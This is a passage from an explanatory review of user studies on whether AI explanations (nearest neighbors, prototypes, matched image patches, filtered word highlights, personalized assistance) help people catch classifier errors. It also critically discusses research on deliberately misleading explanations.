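Examples can also come from the whole training set, regardless of class. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) used this approach and asked 26 participants to think aloud as they made decisions. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

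Each participant first made 16 decisions alone. They then saw the same cases in a new order, with an AI prediction and an explanation. The AI was right on ten of the 16. The explanation was a set of LIME scores or highlights for half of the cases and the two nearest neighbors for the other half. Each neighbor was shown with its true label and the AI's predicted label.

The two neighbors helped people outperform both the AI, which scored 62.5% on these cases, and their own unaided efforts. Accuracy on incomes was 61.1% alone, 60.6% with LIME and 71.1% with neighbors. On biographies it was 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. The paper's counts of individual decisions show where the difference came from:

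| Share of decisions that were right | Alone | With LIME | With two neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Incomes, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biographies, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Biographies, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

When the AI was right, people were more accurate with either explanation than they had been alone. When it was wrong, people with LIME did far worse than they had alone, while people with neighbors did about as well. So the neighbors didn't make people better at handling the AI's mistakes, but they let people benefit from its correct predictions without being misled as often as people with LIME were. No group saw the predictions without an explanation, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in accuracy with LIME came from LIME and how much from the predictions themselves.

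The think-aloud recordings suggest several reasons for the difference. Highlights drew people's attention to particular words before they had formed their own view, and one participant said the highlights made them "think less". Neighbors appeared beside the case, so people could read the case first. People could also learn from the neighbors. When the AI predicted "teacher" for one biography, a participant noticed that it mentioned the same sort of art venues as its two neighbors, both biographies of professors, and correctly overrode the prediction.

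The strongest cue was a pair of neighbors that the AI had also misclassified. Such a pair appeared in 23 of the 78 decisions where people saw neighbors and the AI was wrong, and people got 20 of those 23 right. It never appeared in the 130 decisions where the AI was right. On the other 55 wrong predictions, people were right only 25% of the time, not much better than the 21% with LIME. Most of the advantage of neighbors over LIME thus seems to come from this cue, although the cases where it appeared may also have been easier.

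Software could flag cases where the model misclassified both neighbors, so the reviewer would not have to spot the pattern. This warning depends on the model making mistakes on the exemplars, and many modern classifiers make almost none on their training data. For those classifiers, the exemplars should come from labeled data that the model did not train on.

It may also explain why Wang and Yin had earlier found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature attributions did. They used only examples that the model had classified correctly, which removes the warning. Chen and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it.

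They also describe their numbers as exploratory. The sample was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made people pay more attention than usual. Participants' preferences were again a poor guide to which explanation helped them more. Ten people preferred the neighbors and eleven preferred the attributions, but seven of those eleven did better with the neighbors.

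### Prototypes are a harder test

During training, some image classifiers select small image patches, called prototypes, to represent parts of each class. They then classify a new photo by how closely its regions match the prototypes. Showing people these prototypes seems like an ideal way to explain a prediction, because the model uses them to make it.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two such models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on photos of birds, alongside two heatmap methods. It ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In its version of the accept-or-reject task, participants using ProtoPNet accepted 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones (62.8% and 66.0%). With GradCAM heatmaps, they accepted 67.2% of wrong predictions.

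In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct species. When the model's prediction was correct, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 71.2% with GradCAM. Guessing would give 25%.

One problem is that people judge similarity differently from models. Participants' similarity ratings were almost uncorrelated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and had no reliable relationship to ProtoPNet's. Such a mismatch can expose a mistake, as it did with the lorikeets, but it doesn't help a reviewer detect mistakes if it is just as common for correct predictions.

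These results are limited evidence about ordinary nearest neighbors, because a prototype is a fixed patch that represents part of a class, not an example selected for its resemblance to the input. Kim and colleagues also hid the species names so that participants would have to use the explanations. That makes sense for comparing explanations, but it removes knowledge that real reviewers could use, and it left the researchers without a meaningful no-explanation group. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE hid the models' similarity scores and asked for finely graded ratings of vague concepts, on which people's answers vary widely. More faithful displays might have produced better results, but Kim and colleagues had simplified them because the full versions overwhelmed participants in pilot tests.

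### Evidence from clinicians

Doctors already reason from past cases, so similar examples might suit them better than they suit crowd workers. The evidence so far is mixed, and little of it concerns plain nearest neighbors.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* finds example-based methods promising. Eleven of its 51 studies used them, and in one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the category is broad. Half of the example-based methods it names are counterfactuals (images altered to change the model's prediction), and none is a plain nearest-neighbor display. The review rates about 60% of all its studies as having a high risk of bias. In one study of a prototype model, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong.

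*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists improved more with attributions, which are based on features of the particular image, than with prototypes of a whole class. Like HIVE's findings, this result is stronger evidence against general prototypes than against examples chosen for each case.

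In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians judged 65 images, first on their own, then with a model's estimate, and then also with an explanation that compared parts of the scan to parts of earlier ones. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, though this second drop could easily be due to chance. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

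The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. One agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Clinicians who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, unlike the participants in Chen and colleagues' study, who often preferred explanations that helped them less. But nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used such information to decide who should see the examples.

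## Marking which parts of two images match

A nearest-neighbor display shows the reviewer similar photos but not where to look in them. Someone comparing a small yellow bird with five Wilson's warblers may study the wings and miss the throat. A patch correspondence narrows the comparison by marking two small regions, one in the input and one in an exemplar, that the model treats as matching. For example, the display might put a red box around each bird's head.

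Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two image classifiers that work by matching patches between images. They tested the explanations, which mark the matching patches with boxes, on 709 people. For bird images, the boxes helped people reject wrong labels but also led them to reject correct labels more often. For everyday objects, the boxes made no clear difference.

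### How the two classifiers work

The classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, both start from an ordinary nearest-neighbor search and then refine it:

1. Find the 50 training images that are closest to the input as a whole.
2. Divide the input and each of the 50 images into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and keep the 49 lists of numbers separate instead of averaging them.
3. Match patches in the input with patches in each training image, and score the image on five of the matched pairs.
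4. Re-rank the 50 images by this score.
5. Predict the most common class among the top 20. The confidence score is that class's share of the 20.
6. Show the reviewer up to five of the highest-ranked images from the predicted class, with the five matched pairs marked on each.

The boxes show part of the calculation, because the pairs they mark determine each image's rank. In one example, a plain nearest-neighbor classifier labeled a photo of an ibex against a cloudy sky as a parachute, because many parachute photos have a similar sky. CHM-Corr matched mostly parts of the animal and labeled the photo correctly.

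Both methods measure how different two patches are by their cosine distance. For an input patch with the list of numbers $q$ and an exemplar patch with the list $g$, it is

$$d(q,g) = 1 - \frac{q \cdot g}{\|q\|\,\|g\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists are proportional to each other, and it grows as they diverge.

**EMD-Corr** uses the earth mover's distance, which treats each input patch as a pile of earth and each exemplar patch as a hole. There is exactly enough earth to fill the holes, and moving earth between two patches takes more work the less alike they are. The method looks for the way to fill every hole with the least work. The size of each pile or hole is the patch's weight, which depends on how similar the patch is to the other image as a whole, so a patch of sky counts for little if the exemplar is mostly bird.

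In symbols, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the weights of the input and exemplar patches, each set adding up to 1, and $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from input patch $i$ to exemplar patch $j$. The method chooses the flows to minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} f_{ij}\,d(q_i,g_j), \qquad f_{ij} \ge 0,\quad \sum_j f_{ij} = u_i,\quad \sum_i f_{ij} = v_j$$

The table illustrates this with two patches per image. The weights are in parentheses and the distances are in the cells.

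| | Exemplar's head (0.5) | Exemplar's wing (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Input's head (0.6) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Input's wing (0.4) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The plan with the lowest total cost moves as much as possible from head to head, which is 0.5 because the exemplar's head can receive no more. The remaining 0.1 from the input's head and all 0.4 from the input's wing go to the exemplar's wing. The total cost is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.20. No plan has a lower cost, because the head-to-head flow $x$ determines the other three flows, and the total cost is $0.80 - 1.2x$, which is lowest when $x$ is at its maximum of 0.5.

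With 49 patches per image there are 2,401 possible flows, so the software finds an approximate solution with a standard procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm. It then keeps only the set $L$ of the five largest flows:

$$D_{\text{EMD}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in L} f_{ij}\,d(q_i,g_j)$$

Using five pairs keeps the display readable and lowers accuracy only slightly. On birds, EMD-Corr labeled 84.98% of test photos correctly with five pairs and 85.42% with all 2,401. Giving every patch equal weight lowered accuracy more, to 79.72%.

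**CHM-Corr** finds the matches first and scores them afterwards. A separate network, called a convolutional Hough matching network, picks one partner in the exemplar for each of the 49 input patches. It favors matches that agree with each other about how the object has moved and changed size between the two photos. The software then drops the input patches that have little in common with the exemplar as a whole. Of the remaining pairs, it keeps the five with the smallest cosine distances and averages them:

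$$D_{\text{CHM}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in T} d(q_i, g_{m(i)})$$

Here $m(i)$ is the partner of input patch $i$, and $T$ is the set of five patches that the software keeps.

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr are much slower than ResNet-50. On one graphics processor, ResNet-50 labels 1,000 bird photos in about 9 seconds, while EMD-Corr takes about 32 minutes to re-rank the neighbors and CHM-Corr takes nearly two hours, or 7 seconds per photo. Both are slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary bird photos (84.98% and 83.27%, against 85.83%), but 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate on sketches, artworks and deliberately altered photos.

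### The test on birds

The study gave the accept-or-reject task to lay users who had answered every qualifying question correctly. Each person judged 30 photos from either ImageNet or a dataset of 200 bird species, and about 60 people used each of six displays on each dataset. One display showed only ResNet-50's label and confidence score, and another added plain nearest neighbors from the predicted class. The other four showed the neighbors chosen by EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr, with the boxes either visible or hidden.

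For each display, the researchers sampled 300 correct and 300 wrong predictions. Before seeing each bird photo, all participants saw six pictures of the predicted species, so even the group without an explanation had examples to compare with it.

| Display (birds) | Accuracy | Errors detected | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.50% | 41.22% | 10.22% |
| Plain neighbors | 64.75% | 33.22% | 3.72% |
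| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.12% | 35.36% | 7.12% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 67.64% | 50.34% | 15.06% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.72% | 38.78% | 7.34% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 69.72% | 53.45% | 14.01% |

(The last two columns follow from the accuracy and the overall rejection rate that the paper reports for each display. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the error-detection rate is the accuracy plus the rejection rate minus 50 points.)

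CHM-Corr with boxes did best. Its users rejected 53.45% of wrong predictions, compared with 41.22% for people without an explanation and 33.22% for people shown plain neighbors. Nguyen and colleagues report that people shown either display with boxes were significantly more accurate than each of the other four groups. This is convincing for CHM-Corr, but EMD-Corr's lead of 2.1 points over no explanation is less certain. Individual scores varied so much that a standard t-test on the reported averages would not rule out chance.

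These comparisons are limited because people using different classifiers judged different mistakes. CHM-Corr, the least accurate of the four classifiers on birds, may make mistakes that are easier to spot. The versions with hidden boxes help rule this out because they used the same classifier and the same way of choosing neighbors. Showing the boxes raised the error-detection rate by about 15 percentage points for both EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Without the boxes, people detected no more errors with either display than with no explanation.

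The boxes also roughly doubled the false-rejection rate. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these rates is about the same with and without boxes, so the boxes seem to have made people more willing to reject predictions but no better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. This still raised accuracy in the experiment because half the predictions were wrong and people were accepting too many of them.

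In normal use, CHM-Corr would label about 833 of every 1,000 bird photos correctly and 167 incorrectly. At the rates in the table, showing the boxes would lead people to catch about 89 of those errors instead of 65, but also to reject about 117 correct labels instead of 61. Those 24 extra catches outweigh the 56 extra false rejections only if missing an error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a correct label.

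### Why the boxes made people reject more

Nguyen and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that matching by patches produces more varied examples. Plain neighbors resemble the input as a whole, often including its pose and background, so they can make a wrong label look convincing. An exemplar that shares only a few parts with the input differs from it more visibly. In one case, both the plain nearest-neighbor classifier and CHM-Corr mislabeled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbors accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it.

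The researchers confirmed that plain neighbors were less varied, but they measured this only on photos where everyone who saw plain neighbors had been wrong and everyone who saw CHM-Corr's boxes had been right. Variety also seems to explain only a small part of the gain. People who saw CHM-Corr's neighbors without the boxes had equally varied examples, but they detected 38.78% of errors, only about 6 points more than people who saw plain neighbors.

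The second hypothesis is that the boxes sometimes mark something irrelevant, like a branch or a patch of sky, and people lose confidence in the prediction. This fits the results better, since it would explain why people also rejected more correct predictions. It would also make the boxes less useful than they seem, because a model can use irrelevant evidence and still be right, as the newsgroup classifier did with message headers.

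Neither hypothesis fully explains the false rejections. In some of the correct predictions that people rejected, the bird's most distinctive feature, such as the stripes on a field sparrow's belly, wasn't visible in the photo, so a box couldn't mark it. The study also had no control group that saw boxes drawn in random places. If people rejected just as many predictions with random boxes, the gain would not come from the matches themselves.

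It is also unclear which parts the software should match. When the researchers replaced the automatically chosen patches with five standard bird parts, including the beak and tail, the software's accuracy on birds fell from 83.27% to about 81.5%. They did not test this version on people, who may find a beak easier to compare than a patch chosen automatically.

### Everyday objects

On ImageNet, by contrast, people who saw no explanation scored highest, and showing the boxes changed accuracy by about a point or less. The rates in the last two columns are approximate.

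| Display (ImageNet) | Accuracy | Errors detected | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.56% | 71% | 8% |
| Plain neighbors | 75.76% | 56% | 5% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.72% | 60% | 5% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.87% | 64% | 6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.56% | 59% | 4% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.23% | 60% | 5% |

This may be because most people already know what a tow truck or a hen looks like, so they can check the label by looking at the photo. Examples and boxes save them little effort and might lead them to abandon a correct judgment. When a classifier mislabeled a tow truck as a cab, everyone who saw only the label and confidence score rejected the prediction, but three of the six people who also saw similar cabs accepted it. The ImageNet photos that people most often misjudged were mainly of dogs, cats and related animals, many of them breeds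 that a lay person might not recognize.

However, the evidence that explanations do harm on familiar classes is weak. People without an explanation judged ResNet-50's mistakes, which may have been easier to spot than the other classifiers' mistakes. Their confidence score was also a probability instead of a share of 20 neighbors. In the 2021 experiment, where everyone judged the same classifier, people with three neighbors scored higher on ImageNet than people with the confidence score alone. The finding that the boxes add little is more reliable because it comes from comparing displays from the same classifier.

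### Two meanings of team accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues also report "human-AI team accuracy", which has a narrower meaning in their paper than one might expect. In the results so far, people made every decision with the software's advice. In what the paper calls a human-AI team, the software accepts its own predictions when its confidence is above a threshold, and people judge only the rest. If the software handles a share $X$ of the photos,

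$$\text{team accuracy} = X \times \text{software's accuracy} + (1-X) \times \text{people's accuracy}$$

where each accuracy covers only the photos that the software or the people handle. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the software handled 88.5% of photos and was right on 89.15% of them. People were right on 84.62% of the rest. Together that gives 88.63%.

The comparison is with software that uses the same kind of threshold but rejects every prediction below it, without asking anyone.

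| Classifier and display | ImageNet, software alone | ImageNet, team | Birds, software alone | Birds, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 86.11% | 88.63% | 87.38% | 87.45% |
| Plain neighbors | 85.95% | 87.24% | 87.40% | 86.66% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 85.91% | 88.02% | 86.88% | 86.86% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 85.36% | 87.89% | 85.48% | 86.25% |

The paper presents these results as the first complementary performance in image classification. Every team beat the software alone on ImageNet, by 2.11 points on average, but the average gain on birds was only 0.02 points. The team without an explanation did best on each dataset, so the ImageNet gain seems to come from passing difficult photos to people.

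Even these figures are estimates, because nobody in the study worked in such a team. The researchers combined the software's results with people's decisions from the main experiment, where half of all predictions were wrong. Of the low-confidence ResNet-50 predictions on ImageNet that people judged, about 90% were wrong, but the paper's accuracy figures imply that only about 63% of low-confidence predictions would be wrong in the full dataset. The team figures therefore give too much weight to how well people handle wrong predictions, and could be too high or too low.

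The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that people who make every decision do worse than the software alone. The paper compares people's accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong predictions with the software's accuracy on the normal mix. If people without an explanation kept the same detection and rejection rates on ImageNet's normal mix, they would be right about 88% of the time, slightly better than the software.

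### Later tests of matching parts

The closest study to a replication is *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers. In it, 18 people with machine-learning expertise, mostly graduate students, judged CHM-Corr's predictions on birds. With the same kind of boxes as before, they judged 72.68% of the predictions correctly. They rejected 60.13% of wrong predictions and 14.79% of correct ones, close to the lay users' 53.45% and 14.01%. Letting people choose the patches did not significantly improve accuracy. The study shows that the rates are fairly stable, but it can't show whether the boxes caused them because no group worked without boxes.

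A related design did much worse. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on for existing classifiers that separates the model's internal numbers into distinct visual features. For each of the features that contributed most to a prediction, the add-on shows the training images that display the feature most strongly and marks the matching part of the input. In a test with 60 people per dataset, participants rejected 44.7% of wrong predictions on ImageNet and 29.4% on birds. On birds, they also rejected 38.9% of correct predictions, so they accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones.

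One possible reason is that the training images can come from any class. If five birds of different species all have a speckled wing, the display shows that the input has one too, but the reviewer still doesn't know whether the predicted species does. CHM-Corr's exemplars all come from the predicted species, so the reviewer can at least make that comparison. The two studies also differed in other ways, and the EPIC test had no group without an explanation, so this may not be the reason.

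In a second test by Borycki and colleagues, people saw explanations for the model's two most likely classes and guessed which one it had chosen. For birds, they were right 55% of the time, significantly more often than chance. A display can therefore help people predict a model's choice without helping them see when that choice is wrong.

That makes it hard to draw conclusions from the newest work. In *ProDG* (2026), people chose which of two sets of example parts better fitted an image, and did worse on birds than on ImageNet. This task measures how well people understand the parts, not whether they reject wrong predictions. A benchmark in *DisParQ* (2026), which needs no reviewers, starts from one labeled part in a photo and tests whether the software's description of that part finds the same part in other photos. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between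 shown and hidden boxes.

Studies with clinicians give little reason to expect larger gains. Nicolson and colleagues tested ultrasound explanations that also compared parts of images. They counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician followed a model estimate that was better than the clinician's own, or ignored one that was worse. Reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians' confidence in their own answers rose slightly but significantly. In a test that *Proto-Caps* describes, scores and example images for features of lung nodules helped six radiologists when the model was right, but tended to mislead them when it was wrong.

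Marking matching parts may work best when each individual has distinctive details. Ecologists often use software to recognize individual animals in photos, then have to confirm each match by eye. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAIR-X, a tool that marks matching details in two photos. Every giraffe has its own pattern of patches, so the marked details line up well when two photos show the same giraffe and look scattered when they don't. On dogs, the tool often matches the eyes and noses of two different dogs of the same breed, which makes a wrong match look convincing. Boxes around the black caps of a Wilson's warbler and a hooded warbler would have the same problem.

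The evidence from users is limited. The team interviewed three giraffe experts, who all found PAIR-X more helpful than heatmaps, but did not test whether it helped them catch more errors. The team also developed a check that designers can run before recruiting participants. It takes correct and incorrect pairs that the model scores similarly and measures whether the marked points line up better in the correct pairs. They clearly did in the giraffe photos, but there was almost no difference in the dog photos. If the points line up equally well in correct and incorrect pairs, marking them is unlikely to help a reviewer tell the pairs apart.

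## Keeping only the features a person considers relevant

Feature attributions for text often highlight words like "this", "movie" and "cast". These words may have influenced the classifier, but a reader can't use them to judge whether a review is positive. A selective explanation is an attribution filtered to keep only the features a person would consider relevant to the task.

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of filter on movie reviews. In one comparison, people who saw filtered highlights detected more errors and also rejected slightly fewer correct predictions, unlike the people who saw boxes on matching bird parts. Filtering made no clear difference in the other comparisons.

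### How the filter works

The idea comes from research on how people explain things to each other. People rarely list every cause. Someone explaining a car crash will mention a sudden lane change but probably not the car's normal highway speed. Lai and colleagues wanted software to be similarly selective.

They trained a classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make a useful number of mistakes. It was right on 85.2% of test reviews. For each prediction, LIME picked the ten words with the highest scores, and the display colored them blue if they favored a positive label and red if they favored a negative one. The filter then takes four steps:

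1. Choose ten sample reviews whose important words also appear in many other reviews.
2. Ask people which words in those reviews matter for judging the sentiment. In the critique version, people agree or disagree with each word that LIME highlighted. In the open-ended version, they write down words of their own.
3. Use the answers to train a small model that predicts whether a person would consider a given word relevant.
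4. In each new review, gray out the highlighted words that the small model predicts are irrelevant.

The small model is a logistic regression. Its input is a word embedding, a list of 100 numbers that represents a word and is similar for words used in similar contexts. Someone who marks "annoying" as relevant therefore also makes "irritating" likely to count as relevant. With $v$ for the word's embedding, and $w$ and $b$ for the numbers the model learns from people's answers, the predicted probability is

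$$p(\text{relevant}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot v+b)}}$$

If $w \cdot v + b$ is 2.2 for "waste", the probability is 90% and the word keeps its color. If it is −1.4 for "cast", the probability is 20% and the word turns gray. The model is trained on randomly chosen words that people did not pick as examples of irrelevant words. Lai and colleagues did not rely on explicit disagreements because people tended to disagree with any word that went against the review's overall sentiment, even if its color was right.

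Suppose the classifier labels this invented review positive: "We saw it as a family, and the story was a waste of a great cast." The explanation highlights "family", "story", "great" and "cast" in blue and "waste" in red. Only "waste" supports the true label, negative. The filter grays out "family", "story" and "cast", so the person checking the prediction sees only two highlighted words and has a better chance of noticing "waste".

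The filter classifies each word without its context, which can cause mistakes. The words it most often grayed out included "no" and "not", although either can reverse the meaning of a sentence. With critique-based input, they also included "bad".

### Two studies with different results

In both studies, each participant judged 20 reviews, and the classifier was wrong on half of them. Each group had about 40 people, and the control groups saw the original LIME highlights.

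Study 1 had 118 participants. Those in the two filtered groups first gave input on the ten sample reviews, and each person then saw highlights filtered by their own judgments. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06), though the open-ended group tended to do worst on both.

The open-ended group gave the filter little to learn from. They wrote down an average of 11.1 different words, while the critique group approved an average of 51.9. The open-ended group's ten most common choices, such as "masterpiece" and "amazing", included no negative words. In one positive review that the classifier had labeled negative, a filter based on open-ended input left "this" and "to" highlighted as negative words, while a critique-based filter grayed them out.

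Study 2 had 161 participants and no input phase. Lai and colleagues took a majority vote of the critique group from Study 1 and trained one filter for everyone. Two groups judged the same 20 reviews as before, with or without the filter. The other two judged reviews drawn at random for each person. Across the two studies, the results for accuracy and overreliance were:

| Whose judgments shaped the filter | Same 20 reviews for everyone | Randomly drawn reviews |
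|---|---|---|
| Each participant's own | No significant gain (Study 1) | Not tested |
| Pooled from earlier participants | No significant gain (Study 2) | Significant gain (Study 2) |

Only pooled judgments therefore produced a measured gain. This doesn't show that they work better than a reviewer's own judgments, because neither kind helped on the fixed set and nobody tested individual input on random reviews. Pooling is still more practical, because providing input made the task more mentally demanding in Study 1, and pooling avoids that extra work.

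Lai and colleagues attribute the lack of gains to the fixed set, because people's mistakes were concentrated on two of its 20 reviews. That can't be the whole explanation, since filtering in Study 1 reduced errors on those two reviews and increased them on others. A more basic problem is that the set has only ten wrong predictions, too few to represent wrong predictions in general. The random reviews came from a test set of 500, which would contain about 74 wrong predictions, so they give a better estimate of the filter's average effect.

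On the random reviews, the gain was large:

| Highlights (random reviews) | Accuracy | Errors detected | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.6% | 55.6% | 6.4% |
| Filtered with pooled judgments | 81.8% | 68.5% | 4.9% |

Overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. The false-rejection rates can be calculated from the other figures because half of the predictions were wrong. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the overreliance and false-rejection rates, rises from about 1.7 to 2.1, so people seem to have become better at telling wrong predictions from correct ones. If the same rates held in normal use, people checking 1,000 reviews would catch about 101 of the classifier's 148 errors instead of 82, and wrongly reject about 42 correct labels instead of 55.

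The main gap in the evidence is that no group saw the predictions without highlights. Part of the gain from filtering may therefore come from undoing harm caused by the original highlights. LIME highlights caused such harm in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews. The evidence also comes from a single comparison between two groups of about 40 people, on a task that most people can do without help.

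### Why filtering might expose errors

When the classifier was wrong, 35.9% of the original highlights on the random reviews supported the true label, compared with 43.5% of those that remained after filtering. When the classifier was right, the share barely changed (77.7% before filtering and 79.2% after). Irrelevant words seem to have contributed disproportionately to the wrong predictions. Once the filter grayed them out, words that carried sentiment made up more of the display, and these supported the true label more often.

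This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Even after filtering, most highlights on wrong predictions supported the wrong label. The share supporting the true label also rose on the fixed set, where people did not detect more errors. A designer can calculate this share from labeled test data before recruiting reviewers. Filtering can't help people detect errors in this way unless it raises the share on wrong predictions, and even then it may not help.

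The gray words might also help by showing the reviewer where the model's reasoning differs from a person's, as Lai and colleagues suggest. A prediction with eight of its ten words in gray looks badly supported. However, if people were mainly reacting to the amount of gray, they would probably also have rejected more correct predictions made for poor reasons, and false rejections did not rise. The study didn't test the two explanations separately.

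Either way, the people who provide the judgments must know what matters for the task. Almost anyone can say that "waste" is relevant to a movie review and "cast" is not. But filtering a medical scan by laypeople's judgments could gray out what a radiologist needs to see, so Lai and colleagues suggest asking experts for such tasks. They also expect filtering to be harder with tables of data, where the importance of a feature such as age can depend on its value.

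### The conflict with faithfulness

Filtering an attribution by what people consider sensible could make the model look more sensible than it is. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for criminal-justice decisions that used race and gender. They then generated an explanation that left out both and included features that experts expected to see, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw its actual rules.

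Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match every prediction of a classifier and still mislead people about which features the classifier uses. For example, if other features in the data are closely correlated with race, a set of rules that uses those features can give the same outputs as a classifier that uses race.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but reply that the aim is to help people process information, not to deceive them, and that people should keep control over what they see. Their display grays out irrelevant words instead of removing them, so the reviewer can still see what influenced the model. When faithfulness is critical, as in debugging, they suggest keeping the original explanation and adding extra highlights to the relevant parts. They do not determine when a filter might hide something important.

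The reply is fairly convincing for the accept-or-reject task, because filtering led people to accept fewer wrong predictions on random reviews. They would have accepted more if filtering had simply made the classifier look trustworthy. The reply is weaker when people want to judge the model as a whole. A relevance filter would probably gray out "Posting" and "Host", the words that revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. In both studies, filtering also made people feel that they understood the model better, but neither study tested whether they did. For debugging, Lai and colleagues propose the opposite filter, which emphasizes the features that people find abnormal.

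In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin went much further than filtering. They trained a neural network to predict how people would decide after seeing a case, the AI's prediction and a set of feature scores. They then searched for the scores most likely to lead people to a chosen decision. The only constraint was that the scores had to favor the AI's prediction overall, so the scores no longer described how the model worked.

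When the chosen decision was a best estimate that combined human and AI judgments, the invented scores made people more accurate than LIME or a similar method called SHAP did at predicting incomes, predicting reoffending and detecting biased text. They did not significantly improve accuracy at detecting toxic text. When the researchers instead chose decisions that discriminated by sex, race or political leaning, the same method made people's decisions less fair on at least one measure in the first three tasks. In both experiments, people rated the invented explanations about as transparent and useful as real ones. Reviewers may therefore be unable to tell a helpful filter from a harmful one, so someone else has to measure its effect on errors.

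### Choosing what to show each person

A designer can also choose among whole explanations instead of filtering the words within one. Feng and Boyd-Graber's *Learning to Explain Selectively* (2022) did this for Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question word by word and try to answer before their opponents. Their earlier study, *What can AI do for me* (2018), found that experts and novices trusted and used explanations differently.

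Every player saw the AI's current best guess. For each question, a program called a selector chose which of five aids to add: highlights on the question, similar training questions, highlights on those training questions, a list of alternative answers, and a signal indicating whether to answer now. Highlights on training questions only make sense if those questions are visible, so there were 20 possible combinations.

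The selector had to learn during the game which combination suited each player. It predicted the player's score for every combination from the question, the AI's confidence and the player's past results. It then added a bonus for combinations whose effect was still uncertain, and chose the highest total. For example, it would choose a less tested combination with a predicted score of 0.27 and a bonus of 0.08 over a familiar one with a predicted score of 0.30 and a bonus of 0.02. This method lets the selector try new options without using too many questions on bad ones.

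Feng and Boyd-Graber tested the selector on 20 crowd workers, who answered 60 questions each, and 20 trivia enthusiasts, who played a 144-question tournament. In both groups, players with the selector scored higher than players with any other kind of AI support, including all the explanations at once. The enthusiasts also beat the AI playing alone, while the crowd workers roughly matched it.

These results provide little evidence about error detection. The score rewards speed as well as accuracy. A correct answer earns about 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end, so players could raise their scores by accepting correct guesses sooner, without rejecting more wrong ones. The study also divided the crowd workers among five conditions, so each group was very small.

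Newer work measures reliance on wrong advice more directly, but it mostly adapts the timing of the AI's advice or which side an explanation takes. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used two probe questions with deliberately wrong AI advice to identify people who tended to overrely. In the first experiment, these questions classified people correctly 92% of the time. In the second, 526 people worked on logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. The personalized version varied whether people saw the AI's advice before deciding, after deciding or not at all. For example, it withheld the advice from overreliers when the AI was uncertain.

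Among overreliers, those with personalized help scored 3 percentage points above the AI, while those who always saw its advice first scored 3 points below it. Personalization didn't significantly improve accuracy for the other participants or for the whole sample. The gain for overreliers is encouraging, but it is a gain in accuracy and doesn't show how many more of the AI's errors they detected.

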